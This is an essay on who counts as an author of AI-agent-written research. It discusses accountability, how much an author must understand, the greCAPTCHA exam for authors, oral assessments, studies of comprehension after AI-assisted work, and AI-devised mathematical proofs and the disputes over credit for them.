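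The philosophers Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg, who treated de Prony as the author of his mathematical tables, also ask a harder question, which is who the author is when research is "radically collaborative", meaning that specialists in different fields and places share out the work and nobody has a view of all of it. These specialists constantly make small judgements, such as whether to discard an odd reading or how much evidence is enough, and one laboratory may be more cautious than another. When somebody combines their results, there may be no one who can say which judgements went into the final figure or defend them as a set. The paper could then have nobody who can vouch for the whole of it, even if somebody understands each part.

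Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, argues that few people can answer for the whole of a large paper. He uses David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses their character or commitments. They are answerable for it if they can be asked for their reasons, and accountable for it if others can hold it against them.

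The duties of authorship also differ in how much understanding they require. An author must understand the paper to answer a reader's question with their own reasons, but not to bear the consequences of an error, because a university can discipline someone who never understood it. All 99 physicists could suffer if the paper turned out to be fraudulent, though only some of them could explain any particular page.

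### Parts that no accountable person understands

One reply to Hardwig's case is that the understanding was divided among the physicists. A reader with a question about the photographs could in principle find the people who had analysed them, and those people were named as authors. The obvious rule for a team is therefore that each author should understand their own part.

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, develops this idea for research that people do with AI. Mirończuk argues that an author needs "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution. It applies claim by claim, so nobody needs it for the entire paper. This accepts Levy's point about collaborations but still requires authors to understand what they contribute. It also still excludes AI systems from authorship, because Mirończuk holds that a model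 cannot understand, defend or bear responsibility for anything.

The rule requires much more of the person in the standing example than of the physicists. When 99 people share the understanding, each may have only a small part. When one listed author submits the results of 40 experiments that an agent ran, "their own contribution" could mean only what the person did, which leaves the approving researcher hardly anything to understand. It could also include every claim they present to readers, in which case they have to understand all the important ones. Mirończuk clearly intends the broader reading, since authors need warrant for the claims that a delegated task shapes or supports.

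This broader reading is right because of how reliance on other people works. Hardwig insisted that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. In the physics paper, the chain ends with a physicist whom readers can question and blame, but in an agent-written paper it may end with an agent. Perhaps some agents do understand their results, since an agent that can explain a finding and predict what will happen in a new case does rather well when measured by Hills's abilities. But even an agent with a complete understanding owes readers nothing, and nobody has agreed to stand by its answers. When the chain ends with an agent, there is no person who both understands the part and is accountable for it.

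A defender of the approving researcher could reply that human science has such gaps too. Researchers use statistical software without knowing how it works, and Hardwig observed that neither the experimentalists nor the theorists in particle physics could design, build and maintain the equipment they used. Authors also retire or die, taking their understanding with them. If these gaps are tolerable, it may seem inconsistent to object to similar ones when an agent produces the paper.

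Software and instruments are a weaker precedent than they appear. A standard statistical program performs the same known calculation for thousands of users, who would notice errors. The researcher still decides which calculation to run and what the answer means. An agent may make those decisions itself, in a combination that nobody has tried before. An agent's reliability is also much harder to establish in advance, and Zhang and colleagues found that it varied widely among the agents they tested.

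Agents may become reliable enough to remove this difference. ScientistTwo's reported scores already held up when the code was rerun in an audit. By Hardwig's reasoning, someone with good evidence of an agent's reliability could have good reason to believe its results, and perhaps know them vicariously. But this would only justify believing the paper. If a reader asked why the method worked, the listed author could only repeat that the agent is usually right, and only the agent might be able to explain.

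One person may be able to understand the whole of an agent-written paper, which is an advantage over the physics paper. Repeating what the 99 physicists did would have taken one person several working lifetimes, so they had to divide up the understanding. A competent researcher could probably read the code for 40 machine-learning experiments, rerun the important ones and question the agent about its choices within a few weeks. The researcher who approved the paper could therefore have come to understand it all, but chose not to.

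### How much an author has to understand

It would be unreasonable to expect an author to understand everything an agent did. Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes a basis for deciding what the paper claims or how it supports those claims. The same task can be either. Having a model collect possible references is routine if the author then judges each one personally, but cognitive if the author treats the list as the relevant literature, because the model's selection then determines part of the paper's substance.

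Mirończuk accepts cognitive delegation as long as the author evaluates the output in a way that suits the task. Code needs tests and comparison with reference data, while an interpretation needs comparison with alternatives. The author doesn't have to be able to produce the same output from scratch, but must be able to justify the claims "without treating model outputs as sufficient justification". So the author can't defend a claim by saying that the agent is usually right, or by passing on the agent's explanation without examining it.

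In the running example, the researcher who approves the paper delegated the question, the methods and the interpretation, and evaluated none of them. The researcher who checks the paper delegated just as much but can now defend the results. Mirończuk's approach explains well why the two should be judged differently, even though their disclosure statements might be identical.

One of the tests fits less well. Mirończuk lists a question that researchers should ask themselves about each kind of task they delegate. For statistical or programming work, they should ask whether they can explain the procedure, and for a choice of method, whether they can justify it. For the framing of the research, they should ask "Is this still my research question?", which tests where the question came from. The researcher who checked the paper would have to say that the question was the agent's from the beginning,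 but could still understand why it was worth asking and how the experiments answer it. An author should be able to defend the choice of question, which doesn't require having thought of it.

A workable requirement would cover the claims on which a paper's conclusions depend. A sole author should be able to explain the evidence for each claim, say why the method suits the question and identify the most serious weakness, but need not remember every setting in the code. In a paper with several authors, at least one should be able to do this for each claim. Somebody should also understand how the claims fit together, because the problem that Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg identified can arise even when someone competent handles each part.

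### The referee and the latecomer

A careful referee can understand a paper thoroughly without becoming one of its authors, so understanding alone doesn't make someone an author.

Some referees contribute ideas to the papers they review. A referee might find a gap in a proof and supply the missing step, or propose the explanation that the authors adopt in the final version. Authors usually thank such a referee anonymously, and in an extreme case one could argue that the referee deserves authorship. That argument would rest on the new idea, since a referee who understood the paper just as well but added nothing would have no claim to authorship.

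The researcher who checks the paper is like this perceptive referee, except that the researcher has agreed to answer for it. The researcher also came to understand the paper late, after the agent had chosen the question, run the experiments and drafted the text. Understanding acquired this way might seem second-rate, or might seem to be only knowledge taken on the agent's word.

Hills's account gives no reason to think that understanding a result requires having done the research. Whether a belief counts as knowledge depends partly on how the person came by it, so a lucky guess doesn't count. But some philosophers equate understanding with a set of abilities, and on their view it depends on what a person can do now, however they learned to do it. Someone who learns to explain, apply and criticise a result from an agent's paper therefore understands it as fully as someone who learned the same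 things in a laboratory.

A practical worry, though, is that people may learn less from finished work than from doing it themselves. Mirończuk reviews several experiments on this. In a randomised study by Barcaui, undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a retention test after 45 days than students who had used traditional methods. Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who wrote essays with a language model were less able to quote from their own essays immediately afterwards. Wong and Qiu found that, in a creative task, people who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT did best when they later had to work alone.

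None of these experiments involved experienced researchers, and Mirończuk warns against treating them as evidence about research quality. The participants also had little reason to study the model's output. Someone who spends weeks preparing to defend a paper might learn far more. Still, Wong and Qiu's result suggests an easy precaution. The researcher checking the agent's work could try to work out how to answer the question before reading the agent's solution.

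A finished paper also leaves out things that people who run a project know, such as which approaches failed and which decisions could easily have gone the other way. In the shadow evaluations, for example, one agent argued in its paper that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Somebody could master that argument without learning how little testing supported it. To criticise the paper properly, they would also have to read the agent's logs. Someone who joins a project late can do this more easily if an agent ran it, since people rarely record everything they tried.

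The researcher asserts the paper's claims by publishing them, so they should understand the paper well enough to defend those claims by then. A researcher who signs first and studies the paper only when a reader complains may eventually understand it just as well, but in the meantime readers will have relied on a judgement that the researcher was in no position to make. A researcher who understands the paper before submitting it can also prevent errors rather than only help to correct them later.

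### Believing that one understands

Even a conscientious researcher could wrongly believe they had understood a paper. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They argue that people in any group that divides knowledge among its members tend to mistake other members' understanding for their own. In one experiment, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. Other studies found that people overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations, and that students did the same when they answered test questions with AI assistance.

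The illusion is especially strong for explanations, more so than for facts or procedures. This is a problem for authors, because a reader who questions a paper will want explanations. Messeri and Crockett expect the danger to be greater when researchers use AI outside their own field, and smaller for tasks such as producing code that the researchers could have written themselves given enough time. They don't expect better technology to solve the problem, because the problem comes from trusting the system, and people may trust a more convincing system more.

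They also describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that AI tools can test. The researcher in the standing example could easily be under this illusion. Forty experiments look thorough, and a person who didn't choose them may not notice that they are all variations on the same idea.

This evidence doesn't show that working with AI always produces an illusion. Many of the participants were members of the public or students, not scientists who had studied their own papers for weeks. Several of these illusions are also much older than AI, as Messeri and Crockett acknowledge, so the 99 physicists must have been prone to them too. But a physicist who misunderstood the photographs was likely to meet a colleague who knew better, whereas the sole author of an agent-written paper may have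 nobody to correct them until the reviews arrive. Messeri and Crockett recommend working in diverse teams as one protection.

Mirończuk argues that the central danger is accepting a plausible output in place of one's own understanding and justification, rather than using a model at all. On this view, an author can guard against this by trying to reconstruct the reasoning. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) assumes that AI is highly competent at research and proposes a framework for science based on human understanding and direction. It treats the ongoing loss of understanding in science as an objection that needs an answer.

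*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) makes the different point that institutions can go wrong even when nobody is under an illusion. Everyone involved may realise that a model merely predicts text, and an institution can still record a well-formed document as an intellectual achievement. The approving researcher might openly admit to not understanding the paper, but a hiring committee that counts publications would give them the same credit as the researcher who spent weeks on it.

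*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks, shows how careful authors can respond to Messeri and Crockett's warning. AI wrote all of the paper except one section, in which the human authors explain how they made it. They cite the warning and list what they inspected by hand, including the statements of the theorems, how the proofs depend on one another, and the experimental logs. They also had the agent weaken or remove claims that rested on small experiments or incomplete evidence, and they ask other researchers to look for overstated claims.

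This is far more informative than a signature, but it shows only what the authors examined, not how well they understood it. Someone can inspect the statement of a theorem without being able to follow the proof. The request for criticism is also reassuring, because people under an illusion of understanding tend not to know where their understanding stops, and these authors at least say where they are least sure.

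### Understanding and the four claims

Understanding has a different relation to each of the four things that someone can mean by "wrote it".

| Claim | Is understanding necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the words | Only a grasp of what the sentences mean | No |
| Originated the ideas | Not for a finding, but usually for an argument | No |
| Understands the content | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition |
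| Answers for the paper | Not for having the duty, but for carrying it out in person | No |

Van Woudenberg and colleagues hold that authors normally know what they are writing about and use their own words. That takes some understanding, but much less than knowing why the claims are true. A press officer can write an accurate summary of a physics result without being able to answer any questions about the experiment. And understanding the result wouldn't make a physicist the author of that summary.

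A chemist who notices that a new compound kills bacteria has originated a finding, even if nobody can explain it for another fifty years. But it is hard to devise an argument without seeing how its premises support its conclusion. A mathematician who can no longer explain an old proof is still the person who found it, because forgetting an idea doesn't change where it came from. Studying an idea later doesn't change where it came from either, and the same is true of a proof that software has verified.

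**Accountability.** The researcher who approves the paper owes readers an explanation because they signed it, even if they don't understand it. A referee doesn't take on that duty by being well informed. But an author can owe an explanation without being able to give one. A sole author who plans to hire an expert if a reader complains has released the paper before anyone accountable for it could judge whether it was sound.

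Directing an agent doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the standing example, the directing researcher also checks the results. If they had chosen the question and corrected the agent's course but skipped the checking, some of the paper's ideas would be theirs, but they might be unable to defend its findings. The checking researcher would be the better person to ask about those findings, even though they originated almost nothing in the paper.

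## Can an author's understanding be tested?

A 15-minute exam can usually distinguish someone who worked on a paper from someone who has barely read it. But it fails about one real author in five, and it can't show who had the paper's ideas or whether anybody checked them. A journal could reasonably use such an exam to decide which authors to question further, but not whose papers to reject.

### The greCAPTCHA exam

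A signed declaration of responsibility doesn't show that an author understands the paper, so Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) propose in *greCAPTCHA* that authors sit a supervised exam on their own manuscripts. The name combines the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school, with the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

The exam is meant to measure "capacity to verify", which Payan and colleagues define as the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contributions to a paper. It includes comprehension (grasping the content and its basis) and justification (explaining and evaluating the choices behind the work). Philosophers such as Hills associate much the same abilities with understanding, but an author needs them only for the parts of the paper they take credit for.

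An author uploads the paper and a statement of what they contributed. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the prototype, then generates four types of question and a marking scheme. The author answers with the paper open, and an automated grader scores each answer out of 100.

| Type | What the author has to do | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error (multiple choice) | Pick the version of a claim that matches the paper | Which of four scales had a reliability score of 0.82: autonomy, privacy, fairness or transparency? |
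| Unstated rationale | Justify a choice that the paper doesn't explain | Why did everyone see the scenarios without sensors before those with sensors, and how does this complicate the results? |
| Background knowledge | Explain a concept that the paper uses but doesn't define | What does the Mann-Whitney test do, what does it assume, and why does it matter for these comparisons? |
| Failure mode | Name a realistic condition under which the method or finding would break down, and say why | When might learners stop preferring the system's hints to a teacher's help? |

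The three types of question with written answers avoid anything the paper already explains, because authors can look that up. Answers to failure-mode questions also earn no marks for criticisms that would fit almost any study, such as that the sample is small.

### How 31 researchers did

Payan and colleagues tried the exam on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students and postdocs in computing and cognitive science. Each person answered eight questions, two of each type, about a paper they had contributed to substantially, and eight about an unfamiliar paper. The unfamiliar paper came from their own field for about half of them and from a distant field for the rest. They had 15 minutes per paper and did not know exactly what the exam was for.

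The average score was 49.7 on people's own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two with a statistic called the AUC (area under the curve), which was 0.90. This means that if we pick one own-paper exam and one unfamiliar-paper exam at random, the own-paper exam will have the higher score about 90% of the time. The AUC would be 0.5 if the scores were no better than chance at separating the two, and 1 if they separated them perfectly.

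The multiple-choice questions were nearly useless (AUC 0.595) because people could search the paper for the answers. Removing them raised the exam's AUC to 0.934. Failure-mode questions showed one of the clearest differences, with people averaging 34.5 on their own papers and 5.7 on unfamiliar ones.

People who knew the field of the unfamiliar paper did not score significantly higher on it than people who didn't. Payan and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam measures knowledge of the particular paper. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the data are compatible with specialists having an advantage of nearly 13 points, which would be more than half the gap between authors and non-authors.

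### What the error rate would mean for 1,000 submissions

The AUC summarizes performance across every possible pass mark, but a journal would have to choose one. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%, so about a fifth of authors would fail the exam on their own papers.

Suppose a conference examines one author for each of 1,000 submissions, and 100 of these authors don't understand their papers. Suppose also that the exam catches 90% of them.

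| | Fail the exam | Pass the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 authors who lack understanding | 90 (assumed) | 10 |
| 900 authors who understand their papers | 180 | 720 |
| All 1,000 authors | 270 | 730 |

If 100 out of 1,000 authors lacked understanding of their papers, and 90 of them failed an exam along with a fifth of the 900 competent authors, only a third of the 270 who failed would lack understanding. A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if all 100 failed, they would make up only 36% of the failures, because 180 competent authors would fail as well.

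A pass would be more informative than a failure. Only 10 of the 730 authors who passed, or 1.4%, would lack understanding, compared with 10% of everyone who took the exam. The conference could therefore save time by questioning only the 270 who failed, as long as it didn't treat failure as proof. If half the authors lacked understanding, 82% of those who failed would lack it, so the exam would work better on papers that editors already had reason to doubt.

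Payan and colleagues compare their error rate favourably with peer review, in which experts disagree about the relative ranking of papers between a quarter and a third of the time. This is not very reassuring, because an author judged not to understand their own work may find it hard to get a job, whereas a poorly ranked paper can go to another journal. Payan and colleagues agree that a low score should not by itself establish that an author broke the rules. Several participants suggested three bands, with automatic rejection for the worst scores, extra screening for middling ones and normal review for the rest. This would still reject some competent authors unless the lowest band was very narrow.

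### Authors who did badly on their own papers

Some of the authors who failed may have deserved to, since two seem to have had real gaps in their understanding. One admitted not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with, and scored 0 on the background questions about their own paper. The other scored 17.5 on these questions and said that people in their field know which statistical methods to use but not always why.

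Three junior researchers scored lower on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues think this probably shows a real lack of understanding of their fields, but the cases are quite different. One researcher acknowledged gaps and asked for a copy of the questions to study, which supports that reading. Another protested "I made this up myself" when the grader rejected their account of something they had devised. The third had left the research area for a job in industry, ran short of time, and had spent an hour preparing the unfamiliar paper, longer than anyone else in the study.

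A fourth researcher scored 53.1 on their own paper and 50.6 on an unfamiliar one they had looked at for five minutes. The unfamiliar paper was relevant to their research area, and they did much better on its failure-mode questions than on those about their own paper. An expert can sometimes see a paper's weaknesses almost at once.

Three others got questions that only a co-author could have answered. One had worked on the theory and didn't know why a colleague had made certain practical decisions. Payan and colleagues suggest letting authors decline a limited number of questions by saying they didn't work on that part. This would be fair in a team, where somebody else can answer. The sole listed author of an agent-written paper should not have this option, since only the agent could answer instead.

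The grading also accounts for some low scores. Twenty-three of the 31 participants were unsure how much detail to give, and 16 disagreed with some of their marks. One found the grader less charitable than a human examiner would be. Another suspected that the unfamiliar paper was seriously flawed, but began to doubt their own competence after scoring 8.4 on it. An exam does harm if it discourages justified criticism, even if its AUC is high.

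The marking was strict and the time was short, so an average of 49.7 doesn't mean that authors understand half of what they publish. But people can clearly work on a paper without understanding all of it. The gaps in people's knowledge of statistics came from relying on mentors and following convention, as researchers did long before they had AI.

Examining only the authors who disclose that they used an agent would therefore be unfair, and would give them a reason not to disclose it. A journal that wants to set a pass mark should first find out how well authors do when examined on ordinary papers. It should then expect an author with an agent-written paper to do about as well on the parts they answer for, which for a sole author means the whole paper.

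### What a pass would show

Nineteen of the 31 non-authors in this experiment had spent five minutes or less preparing the unfamiliar paper, including nine who had not looked at it beforehand. None had supervised an agent. They were most like the approving researcher in the standing example, who reads the draft once. No one in the study was comparable to the checking researcher.

The participants who prepared for longer had mixed results. The researcher who spent an hour on the unfamiliar paper did better on it than on their own paper. But half an hour was not enough for the one who scored 8.4, and another who had an AI system explain the paper beforehand scored 1.3. A better test of the standing example would give researchers an agent and a few weeks, have some of them thoroughly check the paper it produces, and examine everyone at the end.

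If the exam works as intended, the checking and directing researchers should both pass, because they did the same checking. The directing researcher also helped originate the paper, but the exam doesn't measure origination. Someone who bought a finished paper and studied it well should pass too.

Payan and colleagues describe the exam as evidence of authorship, but accept that it cannot establish who did the original work. That evidence is much weaker now that someone can get a finished paper from an agent and study it afterwards.

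Passing an exam on a paper doesn't show that anybody verified it. A researcher might correctly explain why an overlap between training and test data would ruin a result without ever having looked for one in the agent's files. The exam also can't show whether the data are real, since a knowledgeable author can invent them. A journal that wanted evidence of checking would have to ask for records, such as the code the author reran and the errors they found.

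There are also practical objections. Some participants thought the exam partly measured typing, speed or fluency in English. One said they would have to be very invested in a conference to take a half-hour test for it, but added that the test might usefully reduce the number of submissions. Even so, 22 of the 31 participants made comments suggesting that the exam would increase their trust in a conference or journal.

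### Oral examinations

Universities have long questioned doctoral candidates in person about their work in a thesis defence, or viva. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) points out that this lets examiners judge both the originality of the thesis and the candidate's grasp of the subject.

An examiner can also follow up a vague answer or rephrase a confusing question. The greCAPTCHA prototype could not do this, though several participants wanted it to. Asking how an idea developed, what the candidate tried first and why they gave it up may provide some evidence that the candidate originated the idea. That evidence is weaker when an agent did the work, because a person who has read its logs could describe the abandoned attempts convincingly.

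Vivas usually need more than one examiner and take a lot of time, so universities rarely use them for student work other than doctoral theses, except in borderline or unusual cases. *Preserving doctoral integrity* (2025), a study of examiners' views, found considerable differences in viva policy and practice across three locations.

AI could make oral examination cheaper. VivaBuddy, a prototype from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), combines a viva with a comprehension test. It generates questions of varying difficulty about any text a student gives it, provides feedback and then offers a conversation. UTS's *Coauthorship Integrity* presents it mainly as a way for students to check that they haven't handed too much of their thinking to AI. VivaBuddy's developers use the term "coauthorship integrity" for a new kind of evidence in assessment, which concerns whether students understand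 work they produced with AI.

Educators and assessment experts who tried VivaBuddy or discussed it with the developers thought it promising, but a trial with students was still to come. The greCAPTCHA study is better evidence that such questions work, because it compared scores on papers that people had and hadn't worked on. VivaBuddy's more modest purpose is an advantage, though, because an unfair question does little harm when a student is practising on a draft.

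Another system has already examined students for marks. Students on a course about AI products at New York University's business school had handed in thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain the decisions in them. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes an AI examiner, built in response, that talks to each student about their own project. Three language models grade the transcript separately, then read one another's assessments and revise their marks. The first 36 exams cost $15 in total.

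According to NYU Stern, more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities have used the system. The AI graders propose a mark, and the instructor decides. Journals could do the same, which would let a human editor correct the overly strict marking that greCAPTCHA's participants complained about. Students can still cheat when speaking aloud, however, and the International Center for Academic Integrity warns that wearable AI devices could threaten oral exams too.

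### What people retain from work they did with AI

Exams of this kind are worthwhile only if people who work with AI often fail to understand the result. The best-known evidence comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from their own essays, compared with 2 of the 18 people in each of the other groups. By the third session, only 6 of the 18 ChatGPT users still failed.

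In a critical comment on the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants, and they identify contradictions in the reported results. They also question whether reciting a sentence shows learning, since grasping its meaning seems more relevant. Kosmyna and colleagues had asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. The criticism about quoting matters most for authorship, because an author can defend a paper without remembering any of its sentences.

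A larger experiment found that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. On a test immediately afterwards, students who were free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. This contrasts with Barcaui's finding that students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days.

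How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked it to explain things kept their gains in test scores. Those who had it draft for them wrote somewhat better essays at first, but lost that improvement when they had to write without it. The students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a researcher checking an agent's paper would probably do well to ask the agent for explanations, which is closer to what the more successful students did.

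The nearest evidence on people who supervise an agent comes from programming. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer-science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The agent users built more accurate games in less time but did substantially worse on questions about their own code.

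Reviewing the agent's changes carefully may have helped. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them automatically. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and their average was still below the chatbot group's. The task lasted under an hour, so the results are weak evidence about someone who spends weeks on an agent's code.

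*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller difference with a chatbot that could write whole solutions. The 35 participants wrote one short piece of code themselves and produced another with the chatbot, then looked for errors that the experimenters had added to both. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

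People may also forget what they contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 participants came up with ideas and developed them into short texts, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. When asked a week later which ideas and texts had involved AI, they made more mistakes if they had used it. They made the most mistakes when they had used AI for only one of the two stages, and they tended to be overconfident. An honest author could therefore submit an inaccurate disclosure statement, or an inaccurate list of contributions for greCAPTCHA to base its questions on, so keeping a record during the project would be safer.

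Neither group of programmers knew they would be asked about their code, which may exaggerate the problem for authors who expect to defend their work. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and others in which people who handed mental work to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test. The disadvantage almost vanished when participants knew about the test in advance.

Prompts to stop and reflect may also help. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), 64.6% of people who received such prompts while writing with AI could recall their topic about three days later, compared with 45.6% of those who didn't. But only 159 people gave usable answers to the voluntary follow-up, and people can remember a topic without understanding it.

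Announcing an exam before a project begins might therefore help more than the scores. Authors would have a reason to question the agent's choices while they could still change them, and a good question can be useful even to someone who knows the work well. One greCAPTCHA participant was shocked that one of the exam's questions had never come up when they presented their research.

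## What happens when a proof is correct but no listed author devised it?

The theorem is still proved, and people who checked, simplified and explained the proof can be authors of the paper. But they didn't devise it, and most readers would assume from the by-line alone that they had. Mathematicians are facing this problem sooner than many other researchers because AI now solves famous open problems, sometimes with very little human help.

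### Truth without an author who understands

Readers of the agent-written paper in the standing example depend on the researcher's understanding because the researcher's checks give them a reason to believe the results and because they can ask the researcher what the results mean. In mathematics, a computer can do the checking instead.

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B must be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". A program can check such a list line by line without understanding the subject. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says Lean certifies correctness to a considerably higher standard than journals normally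 demand.

An AI can write the Lean version too, because Lean checks the proof mechanically and readers needn't trust whoever wrote it. A person should still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, but this usually takes far less work than following the proof.

A theorem can be certain before anyone understands why it is true. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that some came with Lean certificates, but that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked towards a proof for years, texted that OpenAI's paper felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

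Lean therefore removes one reason for requiring authors to understand their papers. But a Lean certificate doesn't show why a theorem holds, which methods are new or whose earlier work they build on, so readers still need someone who can explain these things.

### The minimum-spanning-tree paper

If a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable, the cheapest set of links that joins them all is a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long wanted a method of finding one whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. They had a method that did this using random choices, but the best method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows so slowly it is almost constant.

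*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) removed that last factor. Aaronson calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

Aaronson quotes the three authors as saying that the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson reports this without questioning the by-line.

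The three authors are unusually frank in their statement. They concede that they did not originate the main ideas and claim only the work that came afterwards. They are close to the researcher in the checking version of the standing example, except that they also changed the argument. They are also close to the people in the purchase argument, who prompt a model with a known question and then learn the answer, but they differ in having simplified the proof. They don't say how much they simplified it. Their contribution would be small if they tidied a few definitions, but large if they replaced half the proof with something shorter.

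Readers may also never see the statement. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another November paper, already cites the algorithm as KPS26, after the three authors' initials. Someone who finds the result through a citation learns who is listed as an author but not that an AI had the main ideas.

Two other papers from the same month are more specific about who did what. The AI disclosure in *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering a first algorithm and a result about the problem's difficulty. The authors list their own changes, including a simpler way of breaking up the network, a replacement for one subroutine and a connection to an earlier paper. They wrote the manuscript themselves and take full responsibility for the results. A specialist could judge from this list how much mathematics the authors added.

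*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) explains where each idea came from. The author gave GPT-6 Astra an earlier proof, which it used to produce a more general bound. Astra later came up with the decisive argument, which improved that bound. Two people suggested the approach for another part of the paper, which began before the author used AI. A colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, mentioned that an algorithm from his own joint work also worked in the setting the author was studying. The author wondered whether it could be the basis of a new method and asked Astra to try. Astra quickly wrote up part of the proof and identified the main obstacle.

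### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) that an internal system had proved this can happen when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Lean, a proof-checking program, confirmed that the proof is correct.

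OpenAI's staff started the agents after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's useful insights and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the result 88 hours after the project began. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

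It is unclear how much of this counts as directing the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. But TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics. If Bubeck is right, the staff mainly decided where to focus effort and supplied few of the ideas, though they still influenced the result more than a customer who picks a finished paper.

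The manuscript lists a single author, "OPENAI". An anonymous Belgian researcher objects in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the company's name doesn't show where the strategy came from, what the staff contributed or what the agents did. Somebody chose the problem, organised the agents, selected their outputs and checked for errors. A company by-line names none of these people, so it is less informative than even the minimum-spanning-tree paper's by-line, which at least identifies who verified the proof.

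### What OpenAI offered Buckmaster

The rumours that prompted OpenAI's project turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. With a lot of help from AI models, they had obtained related results, including a breakdown for fluids without viscosity when a smooth force acts on them. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it.

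OpenAI contacted the pair before its announcement. According to the Belgian researcher's summary of Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI proposed that the pair publish first and OpenAI follow, or that Buckmaster alone write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof and acknowledging that an AI had produced it. Buckmaster says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" because of Alpöge's job at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined both offers.

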